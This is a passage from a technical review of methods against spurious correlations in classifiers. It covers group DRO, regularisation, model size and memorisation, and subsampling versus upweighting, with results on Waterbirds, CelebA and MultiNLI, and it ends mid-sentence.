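The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues come closer to the problem of shortcuts, because they use groups and measure worst-group accuracy. Because the worst group changes as the network learns, the group DRO algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and updates them together with the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists the operations in each step:

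1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on this example and raise the group's weight: $q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell}$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the network with the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

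The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model parameters change. In practice, training uses batches. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a speech recognition paper, gives a version that averages each group's loss within the batch, updates all the group weights, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

An older algorithm put all the weight on whichever group had the highest average loss at that moment. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and updating the weights gradually avoids sudden jumps between groups. They also prove that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. With gradual updates, an epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

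The update rule also explains why group DRO can run out of force. If the groups start with equal weights and every step updates all of them, the ratio of two weights after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{q_g}{q_h} = \exp\!\Big(\eta_q \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\hat L_g(\theta_t) - \hat L_h(\theta_t)\big]\Big)$$

With $\eta_q = 0.1$, a loss gap of 1 between two groups that lasts 50 steps makes one group's weight 148 times the other's, while a gap of 0.001 that lasts 1,000 steps changes the ratio by only 11%. Once the network fits every group, the group weights hardly move and the gradients they multiply are close to zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why group DRO often barely updated classifiers that had already finished ordinary training.

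### Group DRO under three training regimes

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. Under standard regularisation they trained for 300, 50 and 20 epochs respectively, with the usual L2 penalty of 0.0001 for the image networks. Strong regularisation meant a penalty of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping meant a single epoch for the image networks, which on Waterbirds is only about 38 batches, and three epochs for BERT. All figures in the table are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

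| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
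| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard regularisation both methods fit even the rarest group almost perfectly, and on CelebA and MultiNLI they do equally badly on new examples from the worst group. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO is 17 points ahead, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the results in this regime as showing no improvement from it. So the objective can still make a difference in a finite run that ends with every training image classified correctly. Batch normalisation in ResNet-50 may have helped to preserve the effect, but the same network showed no such gain on CelebA.

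In the other two regimes, the network can't fit all the training data, so the objective again determines where the mistakes fall. With ERM they fall on the minority groups, and under the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group is only 35.7%. Group DRO reaches 97.5% because concentrating mistakes on a small group doesn't reduce its objective. Adding regularisation to ERM made worst-group test accuracy much lower on Waterbirds, and regularisation helped only when combined with an objective that protects the small groups.

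It also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. For the worst Waterbirds group, this gap is 40 points under ERM with standard regularisation but 13 points under group DRO with the strong penalty. A plausible reason is that a network with restrained parameters can't store 56 rare images one by one, and has to fit them with features that carry over to new images. The cost in average test accuracy was at most about three points in both regimes. (One caution about the strong penalty is that these runs also used a smaller learning rate, so the penalty was not the only change.)

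In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, the remaining gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps reducing the small group's training loss after it has fallen below that of the others. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

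Groups can still help when they don't match the spurious feature exactly. In another CelebA run, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by whether the person wears lipstick instead of by gender, and added four attributes irrelevant to the shortcut, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

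### Choosing the penalty and the stopping time

L2 regularisation and early stopping both keep the importance weights effective by preventing a complete fit. L2 regularisation limits the size of the parameters, and early stopping limits the number of steps. Byrd and Lipton see it as a difficulty that the theory of importance weighting determines how large a weight should be, but not the regularisation strength $\lambda$ or the number of epochs. In the two-point example, the same weight of 16 puts the boundary at 60% or 90% depending on $\lambda$, and no principle determines which value of $\lambda$ is right.

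A penalty strength that works in one case does not carry over to the next. Sagawa and colleagues needed a penalty ten times stronger on Waterbirds than on CelebA. For BERT, they tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and none improved on having no penalty. On the image networks, they also had to lower the learning rate whenever they raised the penalty, because the penalty interacts with batch normalisation.

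More recent work shows the same dependence for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and acts much like an L2 penalty. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.2% at a learning rate of 0.001. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which develops a related reweighting method, treats weight decay as part of what protects the groups and recommends stronger weight decay when there are more groups or fewer examples in each.

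In practice, people choose these settings by trial, using worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, did this on a large scale. They tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each method, ran each combination five times, and picked the best epoch as well. Sagawa and colleagues had run a smaller search over penalties and epochs. Both compared ERM and group DRO with upsampling (which Sagawa and colleagues call upweighting). Each cell gives the worst-group test accuracy from the smaller search, followed by the one from the larger:

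| Dataset | ERM | Upsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 85.5 | 88.0 / 87.6 | 91.4 / 87.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 79.7 | 83.3 / 84.3 | 88.9 / 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 67.6 | 64.8 / 69.6 | 77.7 / 78.0 |

The balanced methods hardly changed on CelebA, while ERM gained 32 points there and 22 on Waterbirds. Ordinary training with better settings could therefore achieve much of the apparent benefit of balancing on these two datasets. In the larger search, balancing beat ERM on Waterbirds by only about two points, which is within the variation between runs. Group DRO kept a clear lead on MultiNLI. Upsampling had done worse than ERM there in the smaller search, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasized the rare group.

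This kind of tuning needs group labels on the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 17 points for upsampling, 15 for group DRO and 16 for ERM. The choice of epoch can matter even in a simple linear model. On synthetic data with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features, group upsampling reached good worst-group accuracy and then lost it as training continued.

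Larger pretrained networks can lose the benefit in the same way. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 (a newer convolutional network) on CelebA and BERT on CivilComments, with standard settings and no early stopping. Both datasets contain a spurious feature, and they measured worst-group accuracy, though they balanced classes rather than groups. With both upweighting and upsampling, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training to a level no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men, whose images are repeated most often or given the largest weights. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to limit the drop.

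However, Zhai and colleagues cite two broad comparisons on realistic data in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping.

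## Why do larger networks memorise the minority group?

In their 2020 study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models tend to use the spurious feature and memorise the minority images, even when training upweights those images. A large network could also fit every training image by using the core feature and memorising the exceptions, but they propose that this would require more memorising.

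### Worst-group error and model size

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a small residual network (ResNet-10) with group weights and varied its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network couldn't fit the data. It got 12.4% of the worst group's training images wrong, and its worst-group test error was 25.6%. As the width grew, training error went to zero and average test error fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

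The Waterbirds model was a linear classifier fitted to random features of the output of a pretrained ResNet-18, which stayed fixed. Each feature has the form $\max(0, w^\top x)$, where $x$ is the ResNet's output for an image and $w$ is a random direction that training doesn't change. The number of features, from 1 to 10,000, sets the size of the model. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features that still misclassified 17.7% of the worst group's training images. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

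The table gives worst-group test errors in per cent, including those for the synthetic data described below:

| Data | Best small model, upweighted | Large models, upweighted | Unweighted, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | over 60 | over 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | about 44 |
| Synthetic | 28.5 | about 55 | over 48 |

Unweighted training gave high error at every model size. Upweighting reduced that error in small models, but much less in large ones. On Waterbirds, it cut error by about 17 points in the best small model and by less than 2 in the large models.

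Every model in the Waterbirds experiment received the same ResNet-18 output. The small models used it to learn a rule that works fairly well in all four groups. A larger model could have used that rule and memorised the remaining training images. Instead, the large models fit all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but failed on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues use "memorising" to mean fitting examples through patterns that don't carry over to new ones. For the image models, they infer memorisation from the gap between training and test error rather than measuring it directly.

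Strong L2 regularisation reduced the problem without always removing it. With a penalty of 0.1, large upweighted models no longer fitted all the training data, and their worst-group error fell on all three datasets. But a small model still did best on CelebA and on the synthetic data, and the penalty raised the average error of the large models.

### Two properties of the data

The synthetic data have 3,000 training points, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each point has 100 core coordinates, which equal the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise of variance 100. It also has 100 spurious coordinates, which equal the spurious attribute ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise of variance 1. Averaging each set of coordinates divides its noise variance by 100. The core average has the wrong sign for 16% of points. The spurious average almost always has the same sign as the attribute, but the attribute differs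 from the label in 10% of the training points.

Sagawa and colleagues fitted upweighted linear classifiers to random features. The large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. When they replaced the spurious coordinates with noise centred on zero, the large models had the lowest worst-group error. The poor performance on the minority groups therefore came from the spurious feature, not from model size alone.

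They then varied two quantities:

- **The majority fraction** is the share of training points in which the attribute agrees with the label. At 50%, large models had lower worst-group error than any small one. The higher the fraction, the more size hurt. (A higher fraction also hurt small models, since fewer minority points remain to learn from.)
- **The spurious-core information ratio** is $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, the noise variance of the core coordinates divided by that of the spurious ones. It is 100 in the standard setting. Small models beat large ones only when it was at least 1, so that the spurious feature was no noisier than the core feature. Changing it made little difference to small models.

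Size hurt the worst group only when both quantities were high enough. It reduced average error in every setting.

### What memorising costs

To explain this pattern, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a simpler linear model in which they can define memorising exactly. Each input has one core number $x_{\text{core}}$, one spurious number $x_{\text{spu}}$, and $N$ noise numbers that carry no information about the label. The argument has five steps.

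1. **Training selects the smallest norm.** With enough noise numbers the data are separable, so training approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest $w$ with every margin at least 1, whatever the weights.
2. **Noise makes memorising possible.** Each example has its own noise vector, of squared length about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. When $N$ is very large, these vectors are almost at right angles to one another. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to $w$ therefore changes the score of that example and hardly any other, including test examples.
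3. **Memorising adds to the norm.** Raising one example's margin by $c$ in this way adds $c^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to $\|w\|^2$. The additions for different examples simply sum, because the vectors are almost at right angles.
4. **The spurious feature leaves few exceptions.** Suppose that $x_{\text{spu}}$ has no noise and gets a coefficient of 1. Every majority example then has a margin of 1 at no further cost. Each minority example has a margin of $-1$ and needs a boost of 2, which costs $4/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. The total is $1 + 4\,n_{\min}/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples.
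5. **A noisy core feature leaves many.** If $x_{\text{core}}$ has noise of variance 1, it gives 16% of all examples the wrong sign, and many others a margin that is too small. The cost grows with the size of the whole dataset, however few examples are in the minority.

These costs are easy to calculate for 1,000 examples with $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = 1$. The next table gives the smallest squared norm for a classifier that uses only one of the two features, with the best choice of coefficient in each case:

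| Minority share | Spurious feature only | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 463 |
| 20% | 640 | 463 |
| 10% | 361 | 463 |
| 5% | 191 | 463 |
| 1% | 41 | 463 |

The spurious feature becomes easier for the network to use than the core feature when the minority share drops below about 13%. Group weights don't appear in the calculation, so they can't move this threshold. Removing majority examples can move it because that changes the counts. This led Sagawa and colleagues to try subsampling.

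The actual maximum-margin classifier can use both features. At a minority share of 10%, the same calculation gives a squared norm of 225 for the best mixture, in which the spurious coefficient is 1.2 times the core one. This classifier gets 58% of new minority examples wrong but only 1.4% of new majority examples, for an average error of 7%. A core-only classifier would get 16% wrong in every group, so the shift towards the spurious feature lowers average error but greatly raises worst-group error. In the simulations with the same noise levels and majority fraction, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, close to the calculated 58%.

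The published proof allows for a little noise in the spurious feature and works with bounds. Up to very small terms, it shows that

$$\|w_{\text{spurious only}}\|^2 \le 1.72 + 6.81\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core only}}\|^2 \ge 0.127\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

when the core noise has variance 1. With 100 minority examples among 200,100, and the largest noise that the theorem allows, the spurious-only classifier has a squared norm of at most about 1,230. Any core-only classifier has at least 45,600, or 37 times as much.

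The proof must also cover mixtures of these two extremes. The low-norm spurious-only classifier gives an upper bound on the smallest norm. Under that bound, the maximum-margin classifier can memorise at most 1 in 200 majority examples, so it must rely heavily on the spurious feature. For large enough $N$, its worst-group error is then at least two thirds with high probability, which is worse than guessing.

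Without the noise features, the training examples are no longer separable, so the model can't memorise them and upweighting affects the solution again. With unlimited data, the upweighted solution has a core coefficient of $2/\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious coefficient of zero, because the attribute doesn't predict the label once the groups have equal weight. In a case where the minority group makes up 1 in 2,001 examples, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is below one quarter.

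The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, a far more extreme imbalance than in the benchmarks. Waterbirds, for example, has about 19. The simulations and the calculation above suggest that the mechanism also works at ordinary ratios, so the requirement seems to be more a limitation of the proof than of the mechanism itself.

A more serious doubt concerns the assumption that the core feature is noisy. A bird's shape is hardly a noisy clue to what kind of bird it is, though it may be a complicated one. Sagawa and colleagues themselves mention that an accurate rule based on the core feature could require a large norm because it is complex. That seems closer to the situation with photographs. The smallest-norm solution could still favour the background, but the number of memorised examples would no longer explain why.

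### A setting in which size does not hurt

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also analyse random-feature models, but for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Outputs follow $y = \beta_1^\top x + \varepsilon$ in the majority group and $y = \beta_0^\top x + \varepsilon$ in the minority group, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The inputs have the same distribution in both groups. They train by minimising the unweighted squared loss and, when many solutions fit the training data perfectly, use the one with the smallest norm.

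They derive the exact limit of the minority error as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion. The formula is too complicated to show a trend by inspection, so they plot it. For every majority fraction and angle between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ that they plot, once the model has more random features than examples, making it larger reduces the minority error or leaves it unchanged. They don't prove that this holds in general.

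The results conflict largely because Maity and colleagues don't use group weights. In the experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds, increasing model size hurt because upweighting helped small models but not large ones. Without weights, small models already performed poorly. Adding weights to the regression analysis would change its small models but not its large ones, since weights also have no effect on a perfect fit under squared loss.

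The data also differ. When both groups have the same distribution of inputs but follow different rules, nothing in an input reveals its group, and a model has no separate background to use. If $\beta_1 = -\beta_0$, the same input has opposite correct outputs in the two groups, so no model can predict both correctly. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the bird's shape would work for every group.

The choice of regression matters too. In their own simulation, Maity and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers on 400 examples, 95% of them from the majority, with between 400 and 2,400 random features. The majority error always fell as the model grew. The minority error fell when the angle between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ was acute, but rose when it was obtuse. Maity and colleagues only partly explain why this differs from regression, and they leave the classification case open.

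The obtuse angle has a counterpart in the synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues. The best linear rule for the majority groups has coefficients proportional to $1/\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ and $1/\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, and the spurious coefficient changes sign for the minority groups. The angle between these two rules is obtuse exactly when $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$ exceeds 1, which is about where size began to hurt in the simulations. The parallel is not exact, because the inputs in those data do differ between groups. Still, the two studies seem to agree that, in classification, size hurts the minority when the majority's best rule is at an obtuse angle to the minority's.

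Maity and colleagues first tried ordinary linear regression, where the minority error can rise with model size, but set it aside because its results disagreed with experiments on neural networks. That rise doesn't support the memorisation argument, since it occurs even when the two groups follow the same rule. A linear regression model gets more parameters only by getting more input dimensions. With $\gamma$ times as many parameters as examples, the smallest-norm fit misses a fraction $1 - 1/\gamma$ of the squared length of the true coefficients, or half of it at $\gamma = 2$.

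### Larger pretrained networks

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT. They trained each network without group weights on Waterbirds, MultiNLI or one of two CelebA tasks until it fitted nearly all its training data. Size made almost no difference to worst-group error in networks that started from random parameters. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and about the same error on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18.

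In these comparisons, a larger pretrained network has different starting features as well as more capacity to memorise, and those features may represent the shape of a bird more reliably. In the calculation with 1,000 examples, halving the standard deviation of the core noise cuts the squared norm of the core-only classifier from 463 to 79, well below the 191 for the spurious feature at a minority share of 5%. Better features could therefore make the core feature the lower-norm choice even in a very large network. Pham and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it would also have to account for the lack of improvement on CelebA.

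Every run used ordinary ERM, so the experiments don't show whether upweighted pretrained networks get better or worse with size. Pretraining also did not remove the need for group labels. Pham and colleagues' own ERM training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5%, less than half the group DRO figure they compare it with, and they recommend group DRO whenever group labels are available.

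## Why can discarding majority data work better than upweighting?

If a large network prefers the shortcut because it leaves few exceptions to memorise, then removing majority images should take away that advantage. It's odd that this works where upweighting fails, because with unlimited data the two methods minimise the same loss. Stromberg and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the population and that there are $m$ groups. Upweighting gives each example in group $g$ the weight $1/(m\pi_g)$, so the expected loss is

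$$\sum_g \pi_g\cdot\frac{1}{m\,\pi_g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\big] = \frac1m\sum_g \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\big]$$

Subsampling changes each group's share to $1/m$ and leaves the examples unweighted, which gives the right-hand side directly. The loss within each group stays the same because examples are discarded at random. Any $\theta$ that minimises one objective therefore minimises the other, whatever the loss function or the data.

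The proof applies to expected losses over a whole population. On a finite dataset, a large network can bring both training losses close to zero in many ways, so the two methods can lead to different solutions.

### Removing the points that fix the boundary

In the linear case, positive weights don't change the support vectors, so the boundary that training approaches stays the same. Subsampling deletes most of the majority examples, and Idrissi and colleagues point out that some of these are likely to be support vectors. Deleting support vectors can move the boundary even without regularisation.

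The earlier calculation with 1,000 examples shows how far it can move. It gave the squared norm that a classifier needs to fit the training data with only one of the two features, and training favours the smaller norm. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, subsampling keeps 100 of each:

| Training set | Spurious feature only | Core feature only | Worst-group error with both features available |
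|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 examples, any positive weights | 361 | 463 | 58% |
| 200 examples after subsampling | 200 | 93 | 16% |

The cost of using the core feature falls by 80%, because it grows with the size of the whole dataset. The cost of using the spurious feature falls by less, because all 100 of its exceptions are still there. With equal groups, reversing the sign of the spurious coefficient leaves the total cost unchanged, so the best coefficient is zero and only the noise in the core feature causes errors. (The calculation treats the 200 examples as perfectly typical. In a real sample of that size, chance would leave the coefficient somewhat away from zero.)

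Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. On CelebA, subsampling left four groups of 1,387 images each, in total 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best upweighted network, which was small and used all the data, had a similar average error of 11.3% but a worst-group error of 25.6%. These two networks differ in size as well as balancing method. The gap is much wider among large networks alone, where upweighting gave worst-group errors above 60%.

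Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size. On CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data, larger models trained on subsampled data had lower worst-group and average error.

### Extreme values in samples of unequal size

Standard learning theory doesn't predict a benefit from discarding data, because its usual bounds cover the worst classifier that fits the training set, and more classifiers fit a smaller set. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) therefore analyse the maximum-margin classifier in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* Their explanation depends on how far each group's most extreme examples lie from its centre, and it doesn't require memorisation.

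The simplest version has two classes and a single feature. The larger class has $n_{\text{maj}}$ examples centred on $-\mu$, and the smaller has $n_{\text{min}}$ examples centred on $+\mu$, with the same spread. Let $M_n$ be the largest deviation from the centre among $n$ examples. The larger class then reaches up to $-\mu + M_{n_{\text{maj}}}$, and the smaller reaches down to $\mu - M_{n_{\text{min}}}$. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between these two points, at

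$$\frac{M_{n_{\text{maj}}} - M_{n_{\text{min}}}}{2}$$

A boundary at zero would give both classes the same error. But a larger sample usually contains more extreme examples, so the boundary shifts towards the smaller class.

If the spread follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the largest deviation averages 3.85 among 10,000 examples and 2.51 among 100, so the boundary shifts by about 0.67. With $\mu = 4$, the classifier misclassifies 0.044% of new examples from the smaller class, compared with 0.003% for a boundary at zero. After subsampling, both classes have 100 examples, and the boundary varies around zero from one sample to the next. Upweighting would leave the boundary at 0.67 because it doesn't move the extreme examples.

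Subsampling does not help if the distribution has no tails. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over an interval of width 1, so that no deviation can exceed 0.5. The largest deviation averages 0.4999 among 10,000 examples and 0.490 among 100, so the boundary is off by about 0.005. Subsampling leaves two samples of 100, whose largest deviations each fall short of 0.5 by a random amount averaging about 0.01. Half the difference between these amounts also averages about 0.005, so the boundary is no more accurate than before. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, for large samples, there is at least about a one-in-sixteen chance that subsampling does no better than using all the data. This rules out the kind of high-probability guarantee that they give for normal distributions.

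With spurious correlations, the tails affect the direction of the boundary instead of its position. Chaudhuri and colleagues place the centres of the four groups at the corners of a rectangle. One side has length $2\|\mu\|$ and separates the labels, and the other has length $2\|\psi\|$ and separates the values of the spurious feature. If the majority groups reach far enough beyond the minority groups, the majority examples alone determine the boundary. A sufficient condition is, up to small terms,

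$$M_{n_{\text{maj}}} - M_{n_{\text{min}}} \ge 2\|\psi\|$$

Training on all the data then gives the same classifier as training without the minority groups, and subsampling has lower worst-group error with high probability. If the left-hand side becomes negligible compared with the right, as it does for uniform distributions, training on all the data converges to a classifier that uses only the core feature, so there is no shortcut for subsampling to remove.

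The condition is hard to meet. For normally distributed groups of 3,498 and 56 examples, the sizes of the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds, the difference on the left averages about 1.3 standard deviations. The two backgrounds would have to be closer together than that, and even at 1.3 standard deviations the best rule could tell them apart only 74% of the time. Photographs of water and land are surely easier to distinguish. The tails could still tilt the boundary when the condition fails, but the theorem doesn't show by how much. The setting also requires classes so far apart that a line separates all the training data, which keeps every error rate very small. This makes it hard to explain the gaps of 20 or 40 percentage points on the benchmarks, so extreme values are probably a contributing cause at most.

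Chaudhuri and colleagues also looked for the effect in real features. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, reduced the output of its last hidden layer to the four combinations that capture about 99% of the variance, and fitted a linear classifier to them. Balancing the groups by subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear classifier with four inputs can hardly memorise anything, so subsampling can evidently help even without memorisation. But they didn't test upweighting, which might have worked just as well in such a small model. Their evidence about tails is a set of histograms that don't look uniform, which is true of most real features.

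### Tuned comparisons and long training

The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues included subsampling and upsampling, each applied to either groups or classes. Class balancing needs no group labels in training, since it only makes, say, landbirds and waterbirds equally common. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent. The last column averages over the datasets again, but allows only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping:

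| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| Class upsampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group upsampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |

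With full tuning, group subsampling and group upsampling perform about equally well. Their averages differ by 0.4 points, while results for a single dataset vary by one or two points between runs. Without regularisation, upsampling loses 12 points, group DRO about 10, and subsampling only 1.5. The maximum-margin argument predicts this pattern, although it is exact only for linear models.

The training curves also support this. With upsampling and group DRO, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then fell, whereas with group subsampling it stayed fairly stable over long runs, especially on Waterbirds. On that dataset, upsampling did best with a weight decay of 1 and only 3 epochs, while subsampling did best with a weight decay of 0.01 and 175 epochs.

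Idrissi and colleagues note that upsampling for such a short time is a mild form of subsampling, because it draws examples with replacement and misses some of them. If an epoch on Waterbirds consists of 4,795 draws, three epochs include about 3,600 draws from each group. Each waterbird on land appears about 64 times, while 36% of the landbirds on land never appear. Some of the success of early-stopped upsampling may therefore come from leaving out majority images.

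Subsampling also depended less on group labels for choosing settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, subsampling's worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points, which is a large drop but smaller than the 17 points for upsampling. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because an epoch took 5 minutes instead of 33, though the Waterbirds figures show that it may need many more epochs.

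### Balancing classes when the groups are unknown

Class subsampling did worse than ERM on average, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that random discarding can remove too many examples of the smallest groups. LaBonte and colleagues find that this depends on where the small groups are:

- On Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and they include a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of these, and worst-group accuracy falls.
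- On CelebA, the larger class is people who aren't blond, and it contains almost equal numbers of women and men. The small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Class subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

LaBonte and colleagues got their best worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 74.1%, with class subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues found that class subsampling did no better than ERM on CelebA, but their heavy tuning had already raised ERM to 79.7%. Class subsampling therefore seems to have an advantage on CelebA only when models are trained with standard settings, under which LaBonte and colleagues also saw class upsampling and upweighting collapse.

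They propose a mixture of the two methods to limit both problems. It has two steps:

1. Discard examples from the larger class at random until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1.
2. Train on what is left, drawing examples of the smaller class more often so that batches contain the classes equally on average.

A ratio of 1:1 is ordinary subsampling, and the original ratio is ordinary upsampling. CivilComments has 7.85 civil comments for every toxic one, so full upsampling draws each toxic comment 7.85 times as often as each civil one. At a ratio of 3:1, each toxic comment is drawn only 3 times as often, and the network still trains on three times as many different civil comments as under subsampling.

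The mixture did better than subsampling, upsampling and upweighting on two of the three datasets, reaching 81.1% on Waterbirds (ratio 2:1) and 77.6% on CivilComments (ratio 3:1). The gain on Waterbirds was small, since upsampling alone reached 79.9%. On CelebA the mixture reduced the collapse but didn't match subsampling. Choosing the ratio didn't require group labels, because worst-class accuracy and worst-group accuracy selected the same ratios. Discarding examples was necessary. When LaBonte and colleagues kept all the data and only changed how often they drew each class, the results were worse because the batches remained partly unbalanced.

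The same experiments tested the effect of model size, which Pham and colleagues had studied in pretrained networks only with ERM. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, using the best class-balancing method for each dataset. Larger networks then generally had higher worst-group accuracy, with gains of up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger networks had the same or lower worst-group accuracy. This matches what Sagawa and colleagues found with subsampling, but here the networks were pretrained and the balancing used only class labels.

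### What the discarded data cost

Discarding data makes the result depend more on chance. In the generalisation bound discussed earlier, the 4,795 Waterbirds images are equivalent to about 650 images from a balanced population, while subsampling leaves 224. Subsampling also chooses which majority images to keep at random, which adds variation between runs.

Stromberg and colleagues compared subsampling with upweighting when retraining only the last layer, using regularisation so that upweighting still had an effect. Accuracy was similar, as their proof would suggest, but subsampling's results varied more between runs on almost every dataset. They question why researchers so often prefer subsampling. Their objection seems fair for models in which upweighting works, but the case for subsampling rests on large networks in which it doesn't.

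The loss of data can also outweigh the benefit of removing a weak shortcut. In MultiNLI, negation words occur in only 7% of the training pairs, but balancing the six groups leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Group subsampling beat ERM by about one point there, and group DRO, which keeps all the data, beat subsampling by 9 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too strong for such a mild correlation.

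Even when weights do have an effect, equal group weights may be too extreme. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, show this for linear regression with two groups that differ only in their average output, $a_1$ or $a_0$. The model has $d$ input features and a single intercept, so it can't fit both groups perfectly. Group 1 makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the $n$ training examples and a share $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test population, and training gives it a share $q$ of the total weight. If the noise in the outputs has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected test loss for large $n$ is approximately

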